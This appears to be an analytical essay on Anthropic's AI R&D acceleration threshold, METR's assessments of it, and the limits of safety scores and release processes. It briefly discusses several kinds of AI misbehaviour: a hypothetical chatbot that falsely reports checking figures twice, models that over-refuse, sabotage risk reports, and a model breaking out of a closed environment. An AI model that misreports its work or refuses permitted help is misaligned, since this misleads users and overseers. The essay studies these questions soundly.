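Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to its models' most dangerous abilities, has one numerical threshold. It is reached when AI speeds up AI research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the worry that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, people have less time to check that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor. Crossing the threshold does not forbid a release, but by then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

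Anthropic had to clarify the threshold soon after publishing it. In version 3 of the policy, the threshold was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The company explained that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and it put a clearer definition in version 3.1. These two readings can set very different thresholds. For example, if progress depends equally on research work and computing power, and grows with the square root of each, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.4. Doubling the rate of progress would take a fourfold rise in productivity.

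In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

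On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning while the risk is still low.

METR also made its own estimate of the pace of progress, using an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR found this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering interviews and other evidence, METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor was nearer 1.3 or 3.

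A few days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, the company said it believed that using the model internally "does not accelerate our aggregate AI R&D progress by a factor of 2". thezvi gives a point estimate of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) and adds that 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave 2 or more.

The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an update to its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The policy applies when the company can "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. Anthropic explained that it based its determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. This is consistent with its statement, made within a few days of the announcement, that the current model did not double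 the pace of its research, because "expect" also covers the next model.

### Measurement, and what to do when in doubt

Some of the disagreement was about measurement, including which models to count and how to interpret the trend. thezvi reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's most recent internal models and about 1.9 afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he says progress has sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the test scores. If scores keep rising at the faster rate for another year or two without another large jump in the size of training runs, Ord's explanation will become less plausible.

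Whether the threshold has been met also depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. 80,000 Hours reports METR's best guess that about 80% of it comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below the threshold. Using an earlier baseline could raise the factor. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas version 3 of the policy referred to 2018–2024. If progress in METR's period was already 10% faster than in the earlier one, 1.9 becomes about 2.1. People can therefore agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether the threshold has been met, because its wording doesn't make clear which comparison to use.

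Outsiders also have difficulty checking the measurements. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster. This limits how far the public can follow Jeffrey's advice, because people outside the company can apply their own values to METR's estimate but have to take much of it on trust.

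The rest of the disagreement was about how to treat a doubtful case. In August, Anthropic and METR had the same private figures, and both thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. They did not need another measurement to choose between "not yet by a factor of 2" and "roughly two". A factor of 1.97 is hardly less dangerous than one of 2.03, and nobody could measure the difference. Anthropic reported whether its best estimate was above or below 2, whereas METR wanted readers to know how close it was to 2.

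The cost formula shows what was at stake with Mythos 5.2. Suppose one takes the 32 refits out of 100 to mean a 32% chance that the factor is at least 2. (This is generous to the refits, since they reflect noise in the scores but not Ord's doubt or the argument about baselines.) Let A be the cost of adopting the stricter safeguards needlessly and B the cost of lacking them when they are needed. Treating the line as crossed is the better choice whenever

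B/A > 0.68/0.32 ≈ 2.1

Anyone who thinks that missing a real crossing is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm should therefore have acted as if Anthropic had crossed the line. thezvi argued that the company had to treat the threshold as met because nobody could rule out a factor above 2. Given the same estimate of 1.88, that conclusion would follow if the policy were to act unless the developer can show that it is below the line, but not if the policy were to act only when a crossing is more likely than not.

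In other cases, AI companies have sometimes added safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with the safeguards for its High level of biological risk. It called this choice precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the model got four out of ten questions right on one biology benchmark, compared with 1.5 for an earlier model, but did about as well as the earlier model on some others. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, even though it had concluded that the model's worrying behaviour did not amount to a major new risk.

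It can be reasonable to demand more evidence in one case than in another. Filtering questions about biology is probably much cheaper than defending a whole company against the best-resourced hackers in the world, so A is larger for the research threshold. If that was Anthropic's reason for waiting, it is a judgement about costs, which a best estimate below 2 does not provide. Others could challenge that judgement only if the company stated it.

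### Fixing the line in advance

Defenders of premise 4 can accept all this and reply that a company can make the value judgement once, in advance, as safety engineers do. A company that publishes a threshold has in effect announced its ratio of B to A, and anyone can object that it is too low. Premise 4 says that no *further* value judgement is necessary, which is true once the threshold is in force.

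Publishing a fixed limit of 5% makes it harder for a team with a finished model and a launch date to decide that a 6% risk is acceptable after all. Fixed thresholds also help a company treat similar models alike. The argument of November 2026 was possible because Anthropic had given a number, so outsiders could compare 1.88 and 1.97 with 2 and ask why the company had not acted. They can't do this with its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached that threshold but can't tell what result would have counted as reaching it. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but nobody outside the company knows how close that is to the threshold.

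However, a published number leaves some of the judgement undone. "A factor of 2" does not specify how sure the company must be, which baseline to measure from or how much of the acceleration has to come from AI. These gaps began to matter only as the estimates approached 2. Under a more complete rule, the threshold might count as crossed once an outside body estimates at least a 10% chance that AI has doubled the rate of progress since a stated period. In the case of Mythos 5.2, the chance was 32%, so the threshold would have counted as crossed under this rule but not under one that required a chance above 50%. Either rule would have forced the company to defend how it handles uncertainty before it knew which model would benefit.

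A precise threshold also gives a developer a reason to stay just below it. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and thezvi suspects that the company may have weakened the final model to keep it under the threshold of 2, though he offers no direct evidence. If so, the threshold could be said to have worked, since a limit on capability should lead to a less capable model. But it would have failed if the stronger version continued to speed up research inside the company.

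Developers set most of these thresholds themselves, and they bear much of A while the public bears much of B. Newman and colleagues argue that private companies should not decide alone what is "safe enough", and that government, universities and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds. This argument holds even if outsiders are no better at forecasting. In the earlier example, the company and the public could agree that the risk is 5% and still want opposite decisions, because the limit is 10% when only the company's losses are counted and 1% when everyone's are.

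Somebody also has to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that when Anthropic announced it had met its threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. Stronger security could take months to build, while the next model might be ready in weeks. If the policy doesn't specify whether the model must wait for the security, the company has to weigh the drawbacks of delay against the harm the model could do all over again, this time with a finished model and customers waiting for it.

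## Whether a forecast of harm can say what a model should do

*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's reply makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. It then puts the question more simply: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"

What will happen and what ought to happen are different questions. Premise 5, that the score already settles what counts as wrong conduct, is true only if they always have the same answer.

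### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start telling readers how things ought to be. The same step is easy to miss in a safety report:

1. If the model answers this question, there is a 2% chance that someone will be seriously injured.
2. Therefore the model ought not to answer it.

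The conclusion doesn't follow. Someone could consistently accept the first line and reject the second, perhaps because the answer would also save many lives. The argument needs another premise, such as that a model ought not to give any answer with more than a 1% chance of causing serious injury. Even a perfectly accurate forecast can't supply that premise, because a forecast only describes what will happen. Hume's general point is that premises that only describe the world never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.

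In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior found a technical exception to the rule that facts alone can't imply what ought to be done. If tea-drinking is common in England, then either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either … or" statement is true whenever one half of it is. But any claim could replace the second half, so the argument doesn't show how New Zealanders ought to be treated. A benchmark has to support a definite verdict on a reply, and exceptions like Prior's can't provide one.

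A better objection is that "harm" isn't a purely descriptive word. Calling an outcome a harm normally means counting it against whatever caused it, so a forecast of harm does seem to give a reason for acting. But then someone has already made a value judgement in deciding what to record as harm. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman to leave a strict religious community, and she is happier but loses touch with her parents. Two forecasters could predict all of this correctly and still disagree about whether the chatbot harmed her. If a benchmark counts only hospital admissions, forecasting its results doesn't require a judgement about harm, but the forecasts are then purely descriptive and Hume's gap remains.

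### If right conduct means least harm

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an action depends only on its outcomes, and they can supply the missing premise for every case at once. On a simple version of their view, the right action is the one with the lowest expected harm:

expected harm of action a = Σ P(o | a) × H(o)

The sum covers every possible outcome o. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the model takes action a, and H(o) is how bad the outcome would be. A perfect forecaster would know every P, and if people had also settled H, it could calculate the right reply.

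This reply has much in its favour. Many disputes that sound moral are partly about facts. People who argue over whether a chatbot should discuss safe doses of illegal drugs often disagree about what users will do with the answer, and a perfect forecaster would settle that part of the argument. A defender of scores can also accept that consequentialism is itself a moral claim and not a forecast. On this view, people would make that one general judgement and then use the scores to decide each case.

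But the general judgement contains many smaller ones. Optimisation means choosing the option that does best by a stated objective, and Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) point out in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that specifying the objective involves value judgements from the start. If there are several goals, someone has to decide how much each matters. If an advertiser chooses the adverts that hold people's attention longest, the choice is optimal by that measure but may not be best for society.

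A forecast of harm needs a definition of harm. Injury clearly counts, but people disagree about whether to include hurt feelings, wasted time or a false belief that has no further effects. The definition must also include failures to help, because otherwise a model that refused every request would be rated the safest.

H also needs a way to compare harms to different people. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for diet advice, and five of them have had an eating disorder. A frank answer does 10 units of harm to each of the five and none to the other 95, for a total of 50. A cautious answer does 2 units of harm to each of the five and wastes the time of the other 95, at 1 unit each, for a total of 105. Utilitarians add up the harms, so they would choose the frank answer. Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are worse off. If they count harm to the five three times as much, the same forecast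 gives totals of 150 for the frank answer and 125 for the cautious one, so they would choose the cautious answer.

Finally, the formula leaves out duties that don't depend on outcomes. It counts keeping a promise, telling the truth and treating people fairly only to the extent that they change P or H.

### Four conversations

In its November post, Anthropic discussed users who are thinking about suicide. A model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test of refusals and still fail to support these users or direct them to someone who can help. Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company considers turning away a user in crisis a failure in itself.

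A consequentialist can agree with all of this. The refusal rate was a bad proxy, and a perfect forecaster would have predicted what happens to people whom a chatbot refuses to help. But whether the refusal counts as a harm depends on what it is compared with. The user may be worse off than if the model had replied with sympathy and a helpline number, but no worse off than if they had never opened the app. Anthropic evidently makes the first comparison. That seems right, but it relies on the view that a chatbot has some responsibility to a person who turns to it in a crisis.

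Some test developers now try to penalise both mistakes. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced an index that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model that refused everything should do badly. This is an improvement, but a message from a suicidal user fits neither category well, because the model shouldn't refuse it and many possible answers would be wrong.

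Answers to biology questions can also have both legitimate and harmful uses. A researcher might ask, for example, how a virus becomes better at infecting human cells. Ryan reports Anthropic's view that the best response in such areas is "rarely a flat refusal" and that the model should engage with a legitimate request while withholding operational details that could help someone cause harm. A test that records only "answered" or "refused" leaves out this third option. Laufer and colleagues note more generally that optimisation compares only the options someone has put into it.

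With that option included, the harms still have to be weighed. Suppose a million researchers a year ask such questions. Withholding the details delays each of them by an hour, while giving the details adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. The delays add up to about 114 years, which is more than most victims would have had left to live, so someone who simply added up lost time would give out the details. Many people would object that lost hours of research don't add up to a death, or that a chance of mass killing deserves extra weight. They may well be right, but both objections are about how to weigh the harms and leave the forecast unchanged.

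A lie that harms nobody is a harder case for consequentialists to explain. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a column of figures twice. It checks once, gets the right total and tells him it checked twice. He never finds out, and nothing goes worse for him. A perfect forecaster would put the expected harm at zero, yet many people think the chatbot wronged him.

A consequentialist can answer that a chatbot that tells such lies will eventually tell a damaging one, or that people will stop trusting it. That is a sound practical reason to train models to be honest, but it doesn't apply to a perfect forecaster, which could lie only in conversations where it does no damage. Rule consequentialists judge the general rule about lying by its outcomes and then hold each reply to the rule. They can therefore condemn the lie, but they no longer choose each reply by its own expected harm. Others might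 count being deceived as a harm in itself, which puts a duty of honesty into H under another name. A consistent consequentialist can also say that the lie was fine. A developer who takes that position has to defend it as a moral view, because people who disagree aren't wrong about any of the facts.

The last case is about denying someone help because similar users are often malicious. Suppose 1,000 people write to a chatbot in one language, asking how to get back into a locked account, and 30 of them want to break into somebody else's. Another 1,000 ask in a second language, and only 5 want to break in. The chatbot can't tell which users are honest, and a break-in is 50 times as bad as leaving an honest user locked out.

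| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from helping everyone | 30 × 50 = 1,500 | 5 × 50 = 250 |
| Harm from refusing everyone | 970 | 995 |
| Less harmful policy | Refuse | Help |

Although the forecast is correct and the policy minimises total harm, 970 honest people get no help because of what other speakers of their language do. Retributivists object to sentencing by forecast for a related reason, though a refusal isn't a punishment. The formula uses both a user's request and his language as evidence. Some would say the chatbot may consider the request, because the user chose it, but not the language he happens to speak.

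Laufer and colleagues describe how designers often deal with fairness by adding a constraint, a condition that any solution must meet whatever its effect on the objective. Suppose the chatbot has to treat both languages alike. Helping everyone would then cause 1,750 units of harm and refusing everyone 1,965, so it should help everyone. The original policy caused only 1,220 (970 from refusing in the first language and 250 from helping in the second). Equal treatment adds 530 units of harm, about as much as 11 break-ins. A forecaster can calculate that increase but can't determine whether fairness justifies it.

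### Predicting the experts' verdict

Defenders of scores have another reply that doesn't depend on consequentialism. Experts can judge each of these conversations, and a language model could learn to predict their verdicts. If the predictions were good enough, the score would include moral judgement without anyone writing a formula for it.

To validate such a grader, a developer collects a sample of replies that played no part in building it. Experts rate each reply under written instructions, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the developer then compares the two sets of ratings. The simplest comparison is the share on which they agree, but this can mislead when failures are rare. If experts fail 50 replies out of 1,000, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

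κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. Suppose a better grader also fails 50 replies, including 30 of the 50 that the experts failed. It agrees with the experts on 960 of the 1,000 replies, or 96%. Two raters who each failed 5% of replies at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.58. The grader still passes 20 of the 50 replies that the experts failed.

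Graders also make systematic errors. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warnings that graders may favour longer replies or models from their own developer, and may pass a reply because it carries a warning even though it also contains harmful information. The article also reports that on TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, the tested model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Judging research proposals differs from judging conduct, and the 60% figure means little unless we know how often the researchers agree with one another.

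Better graders could reduce these errors, but they would still need human ratings to match, and someone has to choose the raters. Anthropic recommends involving psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk. A psychologist may know best how a suicidal person will take a reply, and a biologist can better judge whether a protocol would work, but neither has special authority on how much inconvenience honest researchers should put up with.

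The raters also need instructions that specify which question to answer. They will rate a harmless lie differently if asked "Would this reply cause harm?" than if asked "Should the model have said this?"

Someone also has to decide what happens when raters disagree. Suppose three experts rate 100 replies. All three fail 4 of them, only two fail another 6, and only one fails another 10. The failure rate is 4% if a failure must be unanimous, 10% if it takes a majority, and 20% if one objection is enough. Three graders, each trained on the verdicts from a different rule, could all match those verdicts perfectly and still apply different standards. Majority voting is reasonable for many purposes, but it may be a poor rule if the one dissenter is the only rater who has treated suicidal patients.

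Even unanimous experts can be wrong. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. A grader trained on psychiatrists' ratings in 1970 might have predicted those ratings very well, and it would probably have failed a chatbot for telling a gay man that there was nothing wrong with him. Predicting that experts would approve of a reply is therefore different from showing that the reply is right. Some philosophers define right conduct as what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. Under that definition, predicting the observer's approval would be predicting what is right, but nobody has ratings from such an observer to train a grader on.

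All of this also applies to human reviewers, who can be biased and whose profession may be mistaken. A learned grader is more consistent and far cheaper than they are, so it makes sense to use one to apply their standard to thousands of replies, but it can't show that the standard is right.

### Who is asking

Raters may also change their verdict when they learn who the user is. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied this with questions about health and money based on Reddit posts. The questions went to three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

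Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each invented user.

| User's vulnerability | Generic rating | Rating once the grader knew the user |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, health questions | 5 | 4 (moderately safe) |
| Medium, money questions | 5 | About the same |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

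Real users often mention their circumstances, so the researchers ran a second study in which they added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, but was still about a point below the rating by a grader that didn't know the user. The researchers used either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same, and the choice between them made no significant difference.

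Kempermann and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they did not check the grader against human experts. The size of the gap depends on how the grader's instructions are worded, and the study used only three invented users for each theme and level of vulnerability. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size because it appeared with all three models and both subjects.

Much of the gap comes from facts about the user. Advice to put spare cash into shares is more dangerous for someone with no savings, and a forecaster who knew the user's circumstances would predict more harm. An average can also hide the risk to vulnerable users. If nine users in ten get replies rated 5 and the tenth, who is highly vulnerable, gets one rated 3, the average is 4.8, which looks nearly safe.

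But the models in the first study had no information about who was asking. Suppose a woman asks how to lose weight quickly, doesn't mention that she has had an eating disorder, and becomes ill after following sensible general advice. The advice harmed her, but whether the chatbot acted wrongly depends on whether it should have asked about her health first, and on how many other people it would be reasonable to question to protect her. People expect a doctor to ask, but not the author of a diet book. Someone has to decide which of them a chatbot should resemble before a grader can mark the reply as a failure.

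### Standards that anyone can read

AI companies increasingly publish documents stating what they want their models to do, which lets people argue with the value judgements in them. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. The company accepts that Claude may not always live up to the text and promises to be open about the differences, for example in system cards. This rightly separates how Claude behaves from how it should behave. If Claude breaks a provision in 5% of tests, Anthropic has learned about Claude's behaviour, but the result doesn't show whether the provision is a good one.

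To score compliance, a tester picks a provision, writes situations in which it applies, and collects the model's replies. A person or a grading model then checks each reply against the provision's text. The tester still has to choose what to count. Business Standard describes an Anthropic method in which one model plays the user over a whole conversation, and the model under test fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. In one example, the user asks for help with a romance scam a little at a time, presenting it as an effort to find a partner for a widowed relative. If 2% of replies are inappropriate and the failures are independent, 18% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one. Both figures are correct, but the second is better for judging how a model handles a scam that no single message reveals.

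Two companies could therefore each report 99% compliance with their own standards while their models gave opposite answers to the same question.

Publishing a standard may create an obligation to follow it. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1964 that someone who promises to pay five dollars ought to pay it, and that this follows from facts about what they said and what promising is. Critics reply that the argument still needs the premise that people ought to keep promises. Either way, a company that invites the public to rely on its standard has arguably made a promise, and a low compliance score is then evidence that it has broken that promise. But a company could keep its promise and still act badly, for example if its standard allowed its chatbot to flatter lonely people into spending money.

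Written standards also don't settle every case. The Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution, deals with one common kind of conflict by ranking instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then users' requests. This ranking doesn't help when the conflicting instructions have the same source. Suppose a user says a friend has confided that he is thinking of killing himself, and she asks for help keeping his secret. A standard that requires the model both to respect people's privacy and to protect life gives it a reason to help her and a reason not to.

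The company could add a rule for secrets about suicide, and it probably should. It would then face further questions, such as what to do if the friend is already seeing a doctor or if telling his family would put him in danger. Anthropic describes Claude partly in terms normally used for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. Such words can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but they also leave room for two careful graders to read the same text and reply and disagree about whether the reply was wise.

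Somebody must also decide which models the constitution applies to. Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models, and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. One of those models could get a lower compliance score for doing what Anthropic intended.

### Can there be a benchmark for ethics?

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that nobody can develop a benchmark that measures how ethical an AI system is. They draw on moral philosophy and on metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. They think it makes more sense to discuss the values of AI systems than their ethics.

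Anyone can check the right answers on an arithmetic benchmark without consulting the people who wrote it. An ethics benchmark has no such answers if there are no moral facts, and even if there are, people have no agreed way of checking them, so the answer key can record only what its writers believe. Philosophers often design moral dilemmas to make thoughtful people disagree, so a model marked wrong on one may have given the answer that a different school of philosophy supports.

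Framing the question in terms of values makes it easier to answer, because values belong to particular people or groups. A tester can check whether a model's replies match the stated values of a company, a profession or a country's voters. The result does not show whose values the model should follow, or whether those values are good.

The case against an ethics benchmark is convincing when the benchmark is a scale that can rate one model 12% more ethical than another, but weaker when it is a test of minimum standards. People with very different moral theories agree that a chatbot shouldn't urge a desperate person to kill himself or help anyone make a nerve agent. A utilitarian may object to the suffering such a reply could cause and a Kantian to how it treats the victims, but both would fail it. Similarly, a driving examiner doesn't need a theory of perfect driving to fail someone who goes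 through a red light.

Even a minimum standard depends on agreement between particular people, and that agreement tends to shrink as the wording becomes more exact. Nearly everyone opposes helping to make a nerve agent, but chemists and security officials may disagree about which facts in a textbook count as help. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications and concludes that no benchmark is neutral, because technical and moral decisions are intertwined in all of them. The review selected publications whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks, so it can't show how often benchmarks go wrong. But AILuminate's makers say their benchmark's guidelines follow US cultural norms, which fits the review's conclusion about neutrality.

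A minimum standard made up only of prohibitions would also pass a model that refuses every question. The standard has to include some duty to help if it is to fail a chatbot that turns away a suicidal user, and people agree less about what they owe one another than about what they may not do. They agree even less about what a model should do beyond that minimum. One model might tell a user frankly that his novel isn't good enough to publish, while another praises the best chapter and suggests a writing class. Both would pass any minimum standard that most people could accept, and a developer would have no reason to prefer either based on their scores.

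## How release decisions combine scores and judgement

Developers use both scores and judgement in release decisions. The process can range from one in which a score alone determines the outcome to one in which a few executives weigh whatever they consider relevant. People make value judgements under every arrangement, but at different stages, and outsiders can see some of those stages much better than others.

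### Scores that decide and scores that trigger a review

When a score alone decides whether a model is released, people make the value judgements beforehand, by choosing the test, the marking rules and the pass mark. A developer might release any model that gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 test requests. Such a rule is easy to apply and hard to relax under commercial pressure, but it doesn't let anyone act on a danger that the test leaves out. Trivial features of the test can also decide the outcome. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with how the answer options are arranged, or with whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. If a model fails 0.9 times in 1,000 in one format and 1.1 times in the other, the developer would release it only if the test used the first format.

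A score can instead trigger a review. People then make value judgements both when they set the trigger and when they decide each case. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate models are dangerous, and the trigger flags 4 of these and 19 of the 95 safe ones. Reviewers examine only 23 models, but 19 of them are false alarms, so they may get used to approving whatever they see. Nobody reviews the fifth dangerous model. A lower trigger might catch it, but would also produce more false alarms.

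### Structured professional judgement

Psychologists developed structured professional judgement, a compromise between scoring and unguided judgement, to assess how dangerous an offender or psychiatric patient is. The assessor must consider a fixed list of factors but uses judgement rather than a points total to decide the final rating.

The best-known example is the HCR-20, whose third version Kevin Douglas, Stephen Hart and colleagues published in 2013. Ten of its factors are historical, such as past violence and problems with employment. Five are clinical and cover the person's recent state, including violent thoughts and poor insight. The other five concern managing future risk, including stress and living conditions. The assessor records whether each factor is present and how relevant it is to this person's violence. The assessor then works out why the person has been violent and how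 it might happen again, plans how to prevent it, and rates the case low, moderate or high.

This leaves room for exceptions like the professor's broken leg, because an assessor can treat one fact as decisive. But the final rating also reflects how much effort the case calls for, so it combines a forecast with a decision about what to do. Two assessors who agree on the chance of violence could give different ratings if only one thinks it justifies closer supervision.

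Assessors often use the HCR-20 with the SAPROF, a Dutch list of 17 factors that make violence less likely. Some belong to the person, such as self-control, and others to the person's surroundings, such as professional care and court-ordered supervision. A patient may be safe partly because he lives on a locked ward, a protection he loses when he leaves. Reviewers of an AI model would likewise have to ask which safeguards will remain after release, because a model that behaves well where staff can stop it may be much more dangerous once anyone can download it.

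Structured judgement doesn't forecast better than a statistical rule. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon pooled 118 samples of sexual offenders, with more than 45,000 people in total. The table gives their results for new sexual offences. Its last column converts these results into the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, assuming the ratings in each group follow a bell curve. Guessing would give 50%.

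| Method | Effect size (d) | Reoffender rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical rule | 0.67 | 68% |
| Structured professional judgement | 0.46 | 63% |
| Unaided judgement | 0.42 | 62% |

The result for structured judgement comes from only a few samples, so its small lead over unaided judgement may be due to chance. Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid reported a more favourable result for the HCR-20 in 2010. They compared nine tools across 28 studies and found that all nine, including the HCR-20 and purely statistical tools, forecast violence about equally well. But they scored the HCR-20 by adding up its items, which turns it into a crude statistical rule much like Burgess's. Their result therefore supports the choice of factors more than it supports the assessor's final judgement.

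The best argument for structured judgement is that it makes every assessor look at the same evidence and plan how to reduce the risk. A developer could get those benefits by writing its own list of risk factors. But psychologists chose their factors after decades of research on who became violent. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models, so a developer's list would rest mostly on opinion about which factors matter.

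### Safety cases and open discretion

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers break the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. British operators of offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, following the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. In a safety case for an AI model, a benchmark score can support one of the smaller claims, such as the claim that the model can't break out of a closed environment.

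People who write a safety case make value judgements when they decide what counts as "safe enough" and how much evidence to demand at each step. A reader can see and dispute these judgements, which is an advantage over a bare score. But the writers may start from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

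Under open discretion, nobody has to consider a particular list or write a particular argument. Executives can respond to anything, including a danger discovered that morning. But they also make the value judgement at the last moment, with money at stake, and may never write it down. If they approve one model and hold back another, outsiders can't tell whether the models differed or the executives applied different standards.

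### How the companies' policies changed

Anthropic began with a nearly mechanical rule. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels. If tests showed that a model had reached the next level of dangerous ability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place or pause. Version 2 followed in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the announcement, in which the company promised a more flexible approach but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

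Anthropic later had trouble telling whether its models had crossed the thresholds. For the threshold on automating AI research, it decided to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It said it did this to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" to comply with its policy. These reports partly replaced the threshold with an argument about safety. Anthropic had already written a trial report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the release of that model in February 2026 but thought the release process was breaking down.

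Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect the same month, still lists dangerous abilities, but now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for each one that catastrophe is unlikely. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, or which safeguards will be enough. It admits that developers may disagree about what makes a good assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

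Anthropic also no longer promises to meet its own safety standard regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises more when it can be confident that its rivals are doing the same.

These two changes need separate defences. Not knowing what the tests mean may justify asking for an argument instead of a score, but it doesn't justify releasing a model when the argument fails. Anthropic defends releasing in that case by relying on its view of competition, which could be wrong even if it is right about the tests.

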